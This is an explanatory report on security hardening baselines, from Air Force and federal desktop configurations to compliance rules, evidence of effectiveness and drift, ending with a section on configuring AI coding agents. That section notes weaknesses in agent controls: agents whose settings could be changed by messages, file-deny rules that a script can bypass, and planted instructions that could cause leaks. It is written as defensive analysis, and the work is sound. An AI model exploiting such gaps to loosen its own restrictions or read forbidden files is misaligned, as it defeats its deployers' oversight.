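John Gilligan, the Air Force's chief information officer, had welcomed the 2002 agreement as a tool for negotiating with suppliers. He complained to Microsoft mainly about cost. According to SC Media's *How to cut patchwork… and save a cool $100m*, the Air Force was spending more on patching its systems (installing corrections from software makers) than on the software itself. Its desktops had hundreds of different configurations, and each patch took a long time to test and install.

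In the summer of 2003 the Air Force began talks with Steve Ballmer, Microsoft's chief executive. The resulting deal was worth roughly $500 million and replaced 38 software contracts and nine support contracts with two. The Air Force expected this to save more than $100 million over six years. The two sides also agreed to develop three or four standard configurations, drawing on the CIS Benchmarks and on federal data. A Microsoft manager said the company would pass on what it learned to its product teams.

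The Air Force had made similar demands before community baselines existed. Route Fifty's *Air Force sets standards for servers* (2008) reports that for more than 15 years it had required IBM, Unisys and other mainframe suppliers to configure their machines in a standard way.

Ken Heitkamp, who led the desktop project, explained in *Air Force Progress in Implementing Standard Desktop Configurations* (2007) that the standard version of Windows XP had its firewall switched on, gave ordinary users no administrator rights and came preinstalled on new computers. The U.S. Air Force's *Comm squadron develops Air Force standard desktop* describes how the project drew on the experience of Schriever Air Force Base, the first base to turn on the new Windows firewall on all its PCs. Under a policy called "comply or do not connect", personnel had to use the standard settings to get onto the network.

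By April 2007, more than 425,000 of the Air Force's 510,198 PCs had the standard configuration, or about 83%. Heitkamp also gives a figure of 92%. The two figures agree if the second leaves out the computers with approved exceptions, of which there were more than 50,000:

425,000 / (510,198 − 50,000) = 92.4%

Units had made 197 requests for exceptions. The Air Force approved few of them, but a single approval could cover thousands of machines. More than three-quarters of the incompatibilities came from programs that required administrator rights or wrote to restricted parts of Windows.

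For Windows Vista, the next version, the Air Force, Army and Navy worked on a common configuration. This took more than 5,000 person-hours of joint meetings, even though they started from an NSA and DISA guide and each departed from it on fewer than ten major points. The experts of 2002 had settled their differences in a day. The comparison is rough, because the new configuration also had to cover performance and usability, but the services were now choosing settings that their own staff would have to use.

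*Thoughts on the United States Air Force Computing Plans* (2004), on the security blog TaoSecurity, asked whether the benefits of standardisation outweighed the danger that one worm, a self-spreading program, could exploit every identical machine. Alan Paller of SANS argued for uniformity in InformationWeek's *White House Sets Single Security Configuration For Windows Computers*. If an organisation has many configurations, he argued, some will be weaker than others, and it has to test every patch on all of them while attackers exploit the flaw. Both arguments are sound, but they concern different attacks. Uniform settings help most against flaws that have a patch and least against attacks that work on the standard configuration itself.

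### An order to the whole government

In March 2007, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) extended the idea to all federal agencies. Its deputy director, Clay Johnson, issued the order, *Implementation of Commonly Accepted Security Configurations for Windows Operating Systems* (Johnson, 2007). Agencies that used Windows XP or Vista had to submit draft plans by 1 May 2007 and adopt the standard settings by 1 February 2008. Johnson cited a "consensus agreement" between the Defense Department, NIST and the Department of Homeland Security. He wrote that the settings made information more secure and lowered costs, but he gave no figures. A critic in Nextgov's *Standardizing & Improving Security* (2008) expected tiny effects on security and enormous costs that agencies had no funding to cover.

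The settings became known as the Federal Desktop Core Configuration (FDCC). *Information Security* (2010), a review by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, lists 674 settings in version 1.0 for Windows XP, Vista, and Microsoft's browser and firewall. Nextgov's *IRS slow to implement computer security configurations* (2009) reports 229 required settings. The two counts probably cover different things, since no single computer ran both XP and Vista.

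OMB also wanted software suppliers to adapt. In June 2007, Evans and Denett (2007), in *Ensuring New Acquisitions Include Common Security Configurations*, recommended contract language with three main conditions:

- The supplier certifies that its applications work fully and correctly on computers with the FDCC settings.
- Installing, running or updating the software does not change those settings.
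- Applications for ordinary users run without administrator rights.

The last condition addressed one of the Air Force's two main causes of incompatibility. It required a supplier to fix an incompatible program if it wanted the sale. Without this requirement, an agency that needed the program had to weaken its settings or do without it.

The government then changed its general purchasing rules. *Federal Acquisition Regulation; FAR Case 2007-004, Common Security Configurations* (2008), published in the Federal Register, took effect on 31 March 2008. It required agencies buying information technology to include appropriate security requirements, including the use of common configurations from NIST's checklist website. *Subpart 39.1* (2026) of the Federal Acquisition Regulation still contained this requirement in March 2026, but its future is uncertain because the government is rewriting its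 purchasing rules. In the new text, *FAR Overhaul*, the section that used to contain the requirement covers risk management instead.

### How far agencies complied

GAO reviewed the 24 largest agencies using data from September 2009, about a year and a half after the deadline. None had applied every setting to every computer the order covered.

| Requirement | Agencies that met it, out of 24 |
|---|---|
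| Apply all the settings to all applicable computers | 0 |
| Put the required language in contracts | 8 |
| Write a plan that covers all seven required actions | 11 |
| Acquire and deploy a scanner validated by NIST | 15 |
| Have a policy for approving deviations | 16 |
| Document deviations fully | 19 |

Every agency instead chose its own subset of the settings, and 11 had finished applying theirs. All 23 agencies that listed their deviations had some that were weaker than the FDCC, and six had 40 or more. The most common deviation, at 21 agencies, concerned a setting that allowed only government-approved encryption methods. Agencies told GAO they had deviated because settings broke applications, conflicted with their own policies or stopped support staff from helping users remotely.

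OMB's timetable made full compliance harder. Agencies had to submit their plans almost three months before NIST published the first test version of the settings. Version 1.0 appeared in June 2008, four months after the deadline for applying the settings, and OMB set no new deadline. By then, NIST had dropped 40 settings from the test version, partly because agencies had trouble with them. Some agencies were also slow. Nextgov reported that the tax agency had set up a project team only a week before a critical deadline, according to its inspector general.

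The guidance on deviations was also unclear. OMB officials told GAO that full compliance meant applying every setting, yet OMB let agencies document deviations. One agency concluded that no deviations were allowed, while others took full implementation to mean applying 85 to 95% of the settings. Agencies' own reports both understated and overstated compliance. When the General Services Administration scanned computers at three agencies, it found more of the settings in place than the agencies had reported. The Interior Department's inspector general found average compliance of 68% and 323 deviations that the department had not documented and approved as its policy required.

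The order still reached many computers. Seventeen agencies reported that at least three-quarters of their Windows XP machines had the agency's version of the baseline. Nobody had measured how many machines would have passed in 2007, so GAO's figures cannot show how much of this was new.

GAO recommended realistic deadlines for later versions of the Federal Desktop Core Configuration (FDCC), such as a Windows 7 version. The Windows 7 version was released as the United States Government Configuration Baseline (USGCB), which replaced the FDCC.

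### Rules that refer to baselines

A rule can also give a baseline weight by referring to it. The strictest of these rules require a particular baseline. Department of Defense Instruction 8500.01, for example, directs the heads of the department's organisations to ensure that all their information technology complies with the applicable STIGs, with some exceptions. Most other rules leave more choice.

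The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to companies that handle card data. IBM's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard 4.0.1 (PCI DSS 4.0.1)* dates the standard's first version to 2004, when five card companies released it. Merchants must report on their compliance every year, and an outside assessor may examine them. Under Requirement 2.2.1 of the current version, in the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), each company must develop configuration standards for all its systems that are consistent with "industry-accepted system hardening standards or vendor hardening recommendations".

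The PCI DSS requirement does not name a baseline, so a company could rely on Microsoft's baseline for Windows rather than the one from CIS. The guidance beside the requirement lists CIS, NIST, the International Organization for Standardization, the Cloud Security Alliance and product vendors as examples of sources. CIS advertises its Benchmarks as "referenced specifically by PCI DSS", but the reference is in the guidance, not the requirement.

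To pass a PCI DSS assessment, a company also needs its own configuration standard, documented and approved by its management. Forvis Mazars' *Considerations for Meeting PCI DSS Configuration Standards* (2025), written from an assessor's point of view, lists the belief that downloaded copies of the CIS Benchmarks are enough among clients' common misconceptions. The assessor compares real systems with the company's standard. A published baseline makes this easier for both sides, because the company can cite it instead of defending every value and the assessor can concentrate on the differences.

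Federal security law is even less specific. As GAO explains, the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 (FISMA) made agencies responsible for developing minimum configuration requirements and complying with them. Agencies carry out the law using NIST's catalogue of controls. Control CM-6 requires an organisation to document settings in "the most restrictive mode consistent with operational requirements", using common secure configurations of its own choosing. NIST's commentary, which STIGViewer reproduces, gives the USGCB and the STIGs as examples.

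FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, used to fill in that blank, with wording that became looser over time. An earlier version, which still appears in Cloudaware's *CM-6 Configuration Settings (L)(M)(H)*, required providers to use STIGs where they existed, CIS guidelines up to Level 2 where they didn't, and their own baselines only if CIS had none either. FedRAMP later required providers to use "the DoD STIGs or Center for Internet Security guidelines", with no preference between them.

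In June 2026 FedRAMP dropped the instruction. The control in FedRAMP's *Configuration Management (CM)* now has only NIST's general wording, so each provider selects its own baseline and names it for reviewers. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026) gives two reasons for the broader removal of its specific values and guidance. Many came from older military and homeland-security practice and did not suit commercial cloud services. Fixed values also limited what providers promised. If FedRAMP required an action every 30 days, providers promised to do it every 30 days, even if they did it daily.

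The ceiling argument is convincing for frequencies and lengths, where a provider can do better than the minimum. It is weaker for a rule such as `PermitRootLogin no`, because no stricter value exists. Removing the named baselines also makes review harder, because a reviewer who could once check a provider against a familiar list now has to judge whether the provider's choice is good enough.

FedRAMP still requires guidance for customers, but the provider writes it. FedRAMP's *Secure Configuration Guide* (2026) requires providers to maintain and make available recommendations for configuring their services securely, including instructions for the most powerful administrator accounts. FedRAMP recommends, but does not require, that providers make these recommendations public and deliver those accounts with the recommended settings already in place. Providers certified under the older process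 generally must adopt the new rules at their first independent assessment completed after 1 January 2027.

State laws are another route. The Center for Internet Security's *Who Is CIS?* counts 11 states whose legislation refers to the CIS Controls, though these are a control framework rather than a baseline.

### Products with the settings built in

Few organisations want to enter hundreds of settings by hand, and suppliers found several ways to sell them an easier method.

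The first products in the federal market were scanners and configuration tools. New Boundary Technologies advertised a "Government Lockdown Solution" for agencies facing OMB's deadline, according to Government Technology's *New Boundary Technologies Releases Windows Lockdown Solution for Federal Government Agencies*. OMB also told agencies to monitor their settings with a NIST-validated scanner, which created demand for these tools when few were available. GAO found that only one was ready in time for the agencies' reports in March 2008, and that NIST validated the next one at least seven months after the deadline.

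A cloud customer usually starts a server from an image, a ready-made copy of an operating system. CIS sells Hardened Images, which already have its recommended settings, and uses the revenue to support its work. Amazon Web Services' *Define and enforce secure configuration standards (hardening)* recommends that customers who have to meet the card standard adopt the CIS Benchmarks and enforce them with Amazon's configuration tools. The card standard lets customers choose their baseline, but those who follow this advice will use the CIS Benchmarks.

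The most convenient method is for the manufacturer to apply the settings before delivery. Route Fifty's *FDCC model branches out* (2008) reported that Dell, Hewlett-Packard and Emtec began delivering the first Vista computers preset to the FDCC in 2008. Government buyers no longer had to reconfigure each machine, and the sellers had a product that met their largest customer's terms. But these were special builds for the government, so they did not change the settings on computers sold to small businesses.

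Paller, who co-founded CIS, had wanted to change the defaults for everyone. He said that CIS existed to build a consensus "powerful enough to get the vendors to sell you safer systems". He thought it unfair to expect users to secure their own systems, and compared it to making drivers install their own seatbelts.

### Whether consensus was enough

The Air Force's experience is the best evidence that agreement among experts did not produce adoption. The Air Force backed the 2002 baseline, but its desktops still had hundreds of configurations when it made its deal with Microsoft two years later. They became uniform only after it rewrote its contracts, ordered preconfigured computers and made network access depend on compliance.

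In the federal case, a published consensus came first, then a large buyer, the Air Force. OMB's order followed the Air Force's example, and most of the scanners and preset computers came after the order. Gilligan justified the Air Force's decision by the cost of patching and the quality of software, so the need for a list that auditors could cite does not explain it. That need matters more for payment cards, where an assessor has to judge thousands of unrelated companies. But the card standard accepts several sources, so it cannot by itself explain why a company would choose CIS over a vendor's baseline. Price, the range of products covered and the available tools probably matter too.

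Consensus did make the later steps easier. The Air Force and Microsoft could start from existing Benchmarks, and Johnson could tell agencies that three departments had already agreed on the settings. Without an agreed baseline, OMB would have had to write its own or order agencies in general terms to be secure, as FISMA already did.

The people who chose the FDCC settings, however, came mostly from the military and security agencies, while the order also bound agencies such as the Department of Agriculture and the Social Security Administration. Many agency administrators "bristled" at the order, according to Route Fifty's *Seller beware* (2008). Officials at one agency later suggested to GAO that a broader group of practitioners should review future versions before they became mandatory.

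In both cases, the requirement came before measured evidence of better security. The card standard's guidance justifies hardening on the grounds that known weaknesses have known fixes. OMB relied on the Air Force's experience at one base and on expected savings when it ordered the settings for the whole government. Three years later, GAO found that neither OMB nor the agencies had developed measures of whether the settings reduced security risks or costs, the two goals of the order.

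## What hardening baselines achieved and where they failed

Officials made large claims for secure configuration, though nobody had measured what the federal desktop settings achieved. Richard Schaeffer, the NSA's information assurance director, reportedly told the Senate that proper configuration policies and good network monitoring could prevent about 80% of commonly known cyberattacks. *Questions about Schaeffer's 80% improvement*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, describes a search for the basis of this figure, which was not in the written testimony. It was also unclear which settings Schaeffer meant.

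Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* (2025) concludes that policymakers still cannot compare which measures improve security most, and that they rely heavily on intuition, anecdote and incomplete data. Some evidence on hardening now exists from insurance records, comparisons with lists of attack methods, and a few small experiments.

### Insurance claims

*Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, published in 2023 by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, compares companies' answers to a security questionnaire with their cyber insurance claims from November 2020 to November 2021. The claims data include incidents that companies reported but that caused no insured loss.

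For each yes-or-no question, the analysts divided the share of companies answering "no" that had an incident by the share of companies answering "yes" that had one. A ratio of 2 means companies without the control were twice as likely to have an incident.

| Control | Ratio | Companies that answered yes |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce and redeploy configuration settings | 5.58 | 96% |
| Software that manages administrator rights on employees' computers | 2.92 | 35% |
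| Advanced security software on computers | 2.23 | 82% |
| Patching high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Phishing exercises at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |

Hardening ranked first among the controls by a wide margin. Marsh McLennan's press release (2023) said the report "directly links" such controls to a lower chance of an incident, but that is too strong because the analysts looked at each control on its own. A company that enforces its settings centrally probably also has more security staff and patches faster, and any of these could explain the lower number of claims.

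A single ratio can be misleading. Companies that required multi-factor authentication (MFA), a second proof of identity besides the password, for all their administrators had a ratio of 0.85. Taken literally, this means MFA made an incident slightly more likely. Marsh McLennan treats the result as no discernible effect, and a plausible explanation is that the companies with this control differed in other ways, for example by being more attractive targets. Such differences could just as easily have inflated the 5.58 ratio.

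The 96% in the top row is another reason for caution. If 1,000 companies answered the question, only 40 said no. If 24 of the other 960 had an incident (2.5%) and 5 of the 40 did (12.5%), the ratio would be 5, but with 3 incidents among the 40, it would drop to 3. A company that lacks a tool nearly all its peers have is also likely to have neglected other things. Insurers had also made hardening a condition of cover, which gave companies a reason to answer yes.

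Finally, the question asks whether a company's tools "enforce and redeploy configuration settings" and doesn't mention a baseline, so a company that strictly enforces weak settings can truthfully say yes. If the ratio reflects cause and effect, it is better evidence for keeping settings in place than for any particular list of them.

Newer data show the same pattern. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) still lists network hardening ahead of incident response planning, which ranks fifth. By then most companies had the common controls. For example, the share of companies with advanced security software on their computers had risen from 82% to 91% in two years, according to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025). Safer companies therefore stood out by how widely they used a control, and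 no longer by whether they had it. Each additional 25% of workstations and laptops with the software was associated with a further 10% drop in the likelihood of a breach.

Other researchers have found similar patterns. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a peer-reviewed survey of 18 studies, ranks reducing the attack surface first and prompt patching second. The attack surface is everything an outsider could try to exploit, and hardening is one way to shrink it. One of the studies found that the number of open network ports at Fortune 500 companies predicted several signs of compromise. But among companies that host websites, size, measured by the number of addresses and domains they managed, explained 71% of the variation in abuse. Adding dozens of security indicators explained only 3% more.

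None of the 18 studies was a randomised trial, so hidden differences between the groups compared may have distorted the results. In one example from the survey, organisations with MFA paid ransoms less often than those without it (69% against 81%), although MFA does nothing to restore encrypted files. Presumably the organisations with MFA were better prepared in general. The survey still defends its ranking, partly because much of the evidence came from companies with products to sell, yet that evidence favours free guidelines and routine maintenance. That is a fair answer to the charge of commercial bias, but it doesn't rule out distortion from hidden differences.

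The survey also concludes that how an organisation implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has the control. Laws that require specific controls, as a compulsory baseline would, are therefore unlikely to reduce risk much.

### Matching rules to attack methods

CIS approached the question from the attacker's side. In September 2021 CIS (2021) published the second version of its Community Defense Model, which tests the CIS Controls against ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques maintained by the non-profit MITRE. As CIS describes it, the method has three steps:

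1. Pick the five most common types of attack. These were malware, ransomware, web application hacking, misuse by insiders and targeted intrusions.
2. Use industry reports to list the ATT&CK techniques that make up each type.
3. Decide which of the Safeguards, the individual actions in the CIS Controls, defend against each technique, and count the matches.

By this count, the full set of Safeguards defends against 91% of the techniques used in the five types of attack, and the cheapest and easiest group alone defends against 77%. For ransomware, the figures are 92% and 78%. The most effective single Safeguard was 4.1, establishing and maintaining a secure configuration process.

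These percentages come from a table that experts filled in, not from attack tests. *An investigation of security controls and MITRE ATT&CK techniques* (2022) defines this sort of coverage as the number of techniques that a control can mitigate according to the mapping. If control A matches techniques 1 and 2 and control B matches technique 3, A scores two and B scores one, even if technique 3 is behind most real break-ins or A stops technique 1 only one time in ten. Covering 91% of techniques also doesn't mean stopping 91% of attacks, because an intruder who finds one way blocked can try another.

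The experts who apply the model also help to write the CIS Controls, so they are in effect marking their own work.

Jarose reports in *Cyber-Attack Defense* that, in the Benchmarks' own mapping, 74% of the rules in the Windows 10 Benchmark correspond to some technique used in ransomware attacks. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 78% above because it counts rules instead of techniques. CIS could raise it by adding fifty more rules against a technique that the Benchmark already covers. Jarose, a CIS engineer, claims only that a matching rule "potentially mitigates, or disrupts" that step of an attack.

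Mappings are useful for planning. For example, only 41% of the Windows rules match a technique used in web application hacking, so a company that runs a public website needs other protection too. Better evidence is scarce. Researchers at Indiana University's CACR looked for systematic studies of which controls work and rejected many sources, including government ones, that had published no method. Their paper, *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls*, names only three that qualified, including the Community Defense Model.

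### Experiments

Only an experiment that changes the settings and observes the result can separate the effect of hardening from the effects of everything else careful companies do, and the available experiments are small.

*Reproducible and Adaptable Log Data Generation for Sound Cybersecurity Experiments* (2021) includes a test of logging settings, which determine what activity a computer records. The researchers staged an attack repeatedly, with the default settings and with recommended ones. Their detection software detected four steps of the attack in every run with the defaults and six in every run with the recommended settings. They warn that an unintended side effect of the change could have caused the extra alerts. The test also measured detection, while most baseline rules aim to prevent attacks.

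Paul and Alsmadi (2026), in *A Unified Compliance Aggregator Framework for Automated Multi-Tool Security Assessment*, hardened Ubuntu Linux servers in two stages. The first disabled root logins and password logins over SSH, turned on the firewall and switched off two unneeded services. The second added dozens of stricter settings. They combined the results of six scanning tools into a score out of 100:

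| | Default | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of CIS rules passed | 57.8% | 58.6% | 67.1% |
| Score for weaknesses visible from the network | 0 | 47 | 47 |
| Combined score | 58.3 | 64.8 | 68.2 |

The firewall accounted for almost three-quarters of the total gain. In the second stage, the server passed many more CIS rules, but its exposure to the network did not change. Part of the firewall's effect comes from the researchers' formula, which reduces the penalty for any machine with an active firewall. The researchers acknowledge that the weights are subjective, and no one tried to break into the servers. Still, the experiment suggests that a few rules can matter far more than the rest.

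Thaw, Barkley and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation-Based Cyber Data Collection Efficacy*, ran a realistic small-business network on the internet for two and a half years with only default security settings, and nobody broke in. The result is evidence against the assumption that attackers will soon break into every unhardened machine. However, a single network with nothing valuable on it cannot prove that defaults are safe, and attacks have changed since then.

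On this evidence, hardening probably helps, particularly by limiting what outsiders can reach. Nobody has shown how much more a full baseline helps than its few most important rules alone.

### Rules that break working systems

Many administrators know about baselines and still do not apply them, because they fear breaking something. *Better Safe Than Sorry!* (Stöckle, Sammereier et al., 2023) found two German municipalities whose systems met only 12% and 35% of the rules in a guide written for them. Their administrators said they had to keep a great variety of equipment available and did not want to tamper with it.

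Newly installed Windows and Office systems pass 17.7% of the rules. At that rate, an administrator with a 500-rule guide starts with more than 410 failures. For each one, someone has to judge whether the rule matters on this server and whether it could disable something the server needs. The researchers estimate that this would take more than six hours even at a minute per decision. There may be very few harmful rules, but testers can't know in advance which ones they are. On one test system at Siemens, they had to leave out 9 of 500.

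The CIS guide for Windows 10 that the researchers used has 507 rules. The number of ways to switch them on or off has 153 digits, so trying every combination is impossible. The researchers instead used a method from software testing that covers every on-off pattern within small groups of rules. With three rules, for example, there are eight combinations, but four of them (none, the first and second, the first and third, the second and third) include every on-off pattern of any two rules. Similarly, 305 well-chosen combinations of the 507 rules include every on-off pattern of any four.

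The method then works like this:

1. Apply one combination to a virtual machine, run tests of the functions that must keep working, and record whether any failed.
2. Reset the machine and repeat with the next combination.
3. Train a decision tree, a simple form of machine learning, to separate the harmful combinations from the harmless ones according to which rules were on.
4. Search the tree for the harmless group that leaves out the fewest rules.

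In simulations, the program found the right answer for 77% of 201 invented sets of harmful rules, including nearly all of those the researchers considered realistic, in which at most six rules interact. They also tested it on a short script that creates and then deletes a user account, which stopped working when the whole guide was applied. In 12 hours on two virtual machines, 156 combinations of rules broke the script and 149 did not. The program identified a single rule as the cause, which requires passwords of at least 14 characters. The script had tried to set a six-character password, and it worked again without that rule.

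Correcting the script would have been better than dropping the rule in this case, since the rule is meant to prevent six-character passwords. The program can find the conflict, but a person has to decide whether to change the script or the rule. The researchers estimate that 30 rented machines could do the job in two hours for about $3, so cost is not much of an obstacle. The harder problem is that the method needs automatic tests of everything that matters on a server, and most organisations have none for their older systems, which are also the ones administrators are most afraid to change.

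### Rules that outlive their reasons

Microsoft's baseline for Windows used to require users to change their passwords every 60 days, and before that every 90. In April 2019 the company dropped the rule. Microsoft's *Security baseline (DRAFT) for Windows 10 v1903 and Windows Server v1903* calls forced expiry "an ancient and obsolete mitigation of very low value" and explains why:

- If nobody has stolen a password, changing it achieves nothing.
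- If a company knows of a theft, it will change the password immediately instead of waiting for it to expire.
- If a company does not know, 60 days gives the thief plenty of time.
- People who have to change their passwords often make small, predictable alterations or forget the new ones.

Not everyone agreed with dropping password expiry. One commenter, who tests companies' defences by attacking them, reported often using old collections of leaked passwords. Such attacks are trivial when a user has not had to change a password stolen a year ago. This is the best argument for expiry, and Microsoft's reasoning does not fully answer it, because a 60-day limit makes year-old passwords useless. Microsoft recommended better protections, including MFA and lists of forbidden passwords, but a company that had adopted neither lost some protection when it stopped forcing changes.

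Microsoft could not put these better measures into the baseline because it could contain only settings built into Windows. An old rule may therefore stay in a baseline partly because the baseline's format cannot include its replacement.

A mistaken requirement may survive in other rules after the publisher deletes it from the baseline, and it takes longer to correct when more regulations repeat it. When Microsoft dropped password expiry from its baseline, one commenter welcomed the change but expected no benefit, because compliance departments would enforce expiry until the rules for card payments and financial reporting changed too. Aaron Margosis of Microsoft replied that the company had no control over those rules and saw no sense in waiting for all of them to change.

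The same draft removed other rules. One required the strongest available disk encryption, although Microsoft's cryptographers saw no foreseeable danger in the weaker default, and switching meant first decrypting the disk, which left it exposed for a while. Two others repeated the default behaviour of Windows. Removing rules like these does not weaken security, and it leaves administrators with fewer settings to maintain and explain.

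### Drift

Drift from a hardening baseline often begins when an administrator fixes an access problem. *From Paranoia to Compliance* (Busch, Klostermeyer et al., 2025), a study of 316 questions about hardening on the Stack Exchange websites, cites earlier research which found that when users cannot open a file or reach a service, administrators frequently grant them more access than they need. The complaint then stops, so nobody has a reason to tighten the setting again. Software updates can also undo a configuration or make it stop working.

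The usual remedy is a tool that reapplies the chosen settings at regular intervals, the subject of Marsh McLennan's top-ranked question. Such a tool also reverses approved exceptions unless someone enters them in its configuration as well as in a written record.

Reapplying old settings is not enough. Stöckle and colleagues describe hardening as a continuous process because equipment, threats and knowledge about insecure settings keep changing. A server that kept its 2018 configuration perfectly would still have forced users to change their passwords regularly after Microsoft dropped that requirement.

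### Late guides and missing guides

DISA's guide for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 came out nine months after the product. An administrator who cannot wait may use the guide for the previous version, but its instructions may no longer apply. In one question that Busch and colleagues collected, someone hardening Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8 needed to restrict the default permissions on files that background services create, but the configuration file that held this setting in version 7 no longer existed.

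Microsoft avoided this delay in 2019 by publishing its draft baseline, with a list of the new settings, just as the version of Windows it covered was coming out.

Many products have no baseline, and none is coming. The CIS Benchmarks cover products from more than 25 vendor families, according to *Complying with Cybersecurity Legislation* (2026). That includes much of what large companies run, but only a small part of all the software in use. CIS's volunteers tend to know popular products, but a hospital may depend on a specialised program that few people outside its field have configured.

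A partial guide can also be confusing. Another questioner ran a web server in a container, a package that holds a program and the files it needs. The hosting company had already applied CIS rules to the machine running the container. The questioner wanted to know whether the rules also applied inside the container, but the recommended tools seemed to check only the machine. The one script that looked suitable was three years old and appeared unmaintained.

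DISA's general requirements for types of product can help where no specific guide exists, and so can a vendor's guide. The survey of 18 studies suggests that a public body could track which configurations turn up most often in real break-ins, much as governments already fund catalogues of software flaws. Remote Desktop open to the internet, which lets people control a Windows computer from elsewhere, would be an obvious entry because ransomware gangs favour it. Such a catalogue would not depend on volunteers, and it would give baseline authors evidence for deciding which rules matter most.

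### Chasing the score

Microsoft noticed that organisations usually judge a compliance scan by the number of failed settings, and that during audits some treat this number as more important than real security. In Microsoft's example, a company with advanced protections lets its passwords last a year. It loses points for breaking a rule that passwords must expire after 60 days, and may have to adopt that limit even though it is the worse setting.

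Compliance with a standard or guideline was the stated motive in 46 of the posts that Busch and colleagues studied. They conclude that operators often apply rules without understanding the effects, and that this leads to errors and misconceptions. The posts don't represent all administrators, since those who had no trouble had nothing to ask, but some of them show what can go wrong. One person wanted to rename the standard folders of a WordPress website "to avoid wpscan", a scanner that looks for known weaknesses in WordPress. If that worked, the scan report would look better but the weaknesses would remain. Another person had followed a WordPress hardening guide and was asking for help because attackers had just broken into the site for the third time.

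Scores can also mislead an honest administrator. As Paul and Alsmadi hardened their servers, the scores from two of their tools fell, because those tools check for altered files and hardening alters files. A manager who saw only the scores would have concluded that hardening was making the servers less secure.

Publishers can reduce the temptation by deleting rules of little value, as Microsoft did with password expiry, so nobody loses points for ignoring them. Auditors can also ask for the list of failures with the reasons, and for proof that the most important rules are in force on every machine. This takes longer than reading a percentage, and people use percentages largely because they are quick to read.

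### Beyond the reach of settings

Even a perfect baseline applied to every machine would not stop some attacks, most clearly those that exploit flaws in the software itself. After full hardening, Paul and Alsmadi's servers still had two known flaws in OpenSSH that only a newer version could fix. The researchers also hardened a server running a practice website deliberately built with security holes. The tools that check settings and files could not detect those holes because they examined the operating system, not the website's code. This gap is growing. CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* reports that Verizon's latest annual study of data breaches found more attacks that exploit software flaws and more that deceive people.

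Attackers often obtain valid passwords through deception, and a system working as configured will accept those passwords. `PermitRootLogin no` does not stop an intruder who logs in with an administrator's personal key and then becomes root as the administrator would. The log will also attribute the intruder's actions to the administrator. MFA makes stolen credentials harder to use, and monitoring can catch unusual behaviour, but both go beyond what a list of settings for one product can require.

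Risks can also arise from connections between systems that are each configured correctly. In 2023 an attacker stole one of Microsoft's signing keys, which are used to certify that logins are genuine. Busch and colleagues attribute the theft to a misconfiguration that had let the key pass from an isolated network to one connected to the internet. A baseline covers how to configure the machines on either network, but it normally has no rule about what may pass between them, because its authors write for one product at a time and cannot know what each customer will connect to it. That omission would be far more serious for AI agents, which routinely carry information between tools.

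## Which settings a baseline for agents would fix

People writing a baseline for a server program such as OpenSSH can go through its configuration file line by line. An agent deployment has no single configuration file. Some of its restrictions are settings in the agent product, while others belong to the operating system, the network or the accounts the agent uses. Baseline writers would first have to decide what is worth restricting. The main candidates are credentials, files, outbound network traffic, tools, approval prompts, memory, time and spending, logs, and the means to stop a run.

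The defaults described here are as of June 2026 for OpenAI's Codex and November 2026 for Anthropic's Claude Code. Both companies change them often.

### Who can change a setting

Claude Code reads its settings from several files, and according to Anthropic, a file's location determines whom its settings apply to. A programmer can have a personal file, a project can have its own, and an organisation can impose managed settings that neither can override. An owner enters these in Anthropic's admin console, for example to stop employees from bypassing permission checks. Claude Code ignores a project file that sets it to start in auto mode or in the mode that skips permission checks. Otherwise, anyone who published a project could loosen the restrictions on the agents of everyone who downloaded it.

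GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, which works on code in GitHub's own environment, has a similar hierarchy. According to GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026), an organisation's administrators can turn on the agent's firewall for every repository (a project's store of code) and stop repository administrators from adding hosts. By default, repository administrators choose these settings.

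The agent may also be able to change its own settings. Codex partly prevents this by making the `.codex` folder inside a project read-only. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined four open-source agents that run on users' own machines. They could change the configuration of two of these agents just by sending them messages. A rule for agents therefore has to specify both the value and where it must be set, because a value in a file that the agent can edit restricts very little.

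### Credentials and files

The credentials in an agent's environment determine which other systems it can act on. An agent on a programmer's laptop can normally use whatever keys are stored there, so the deployer controls most of these credentials. Codex's cloud version has a stricter default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that secrets are available while a setup script prepares the environment, and Codex removes them before the agent starts. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read a project's file of keys and send each key to the service it belongs to, but blocks it from printing a live key or fetching the credentials of the cloud machine it runs on.

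File settings limit what the agent can read and change. Codex lets commands write only in the project folder and temporary folders. A deployer can make particular files unreadable by adding entries that deny access to them. In auto mode, Claude Code edits files in the project folder without asking. It can also read files elsewhere on the computer, but it asks the user the first time.

In Claude Code, a rule that denies reading a file stops the agent's built-in file tools and the common commands that Claude Code recognises. Anthropic warns that the rule does not stop a Python script that opens the file itself. Only the operating system's sandbox stops every program from reading the file, and it is off by default. A computer could therefore meet a baseline that required the deny rule but not the sandbox, even though the agent could still read the file.

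### Egress

The products differ most in what they let the agent contact:

| Product | What the agent's commands can reach by default |
|---|---|
| Codex on a programmer's computer | Nothing |
| Codex cloud | The whole internet during setup, then nothing |
| Copilot cloud agent | Hosts that GitHub requires and a recommended list of others |
| Claude Code in a terminal | No fixed list; the auto-mode classifier reviews most commands that use the network |

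OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes the two phases of Codex cloud. This split lets a setup script download the packages a project needs before the agent has read anything an outsider might have planted. GitHub says it uses a firewall because malicious instructions, or surprising behaviour by Copilot itself, could cause leaks.

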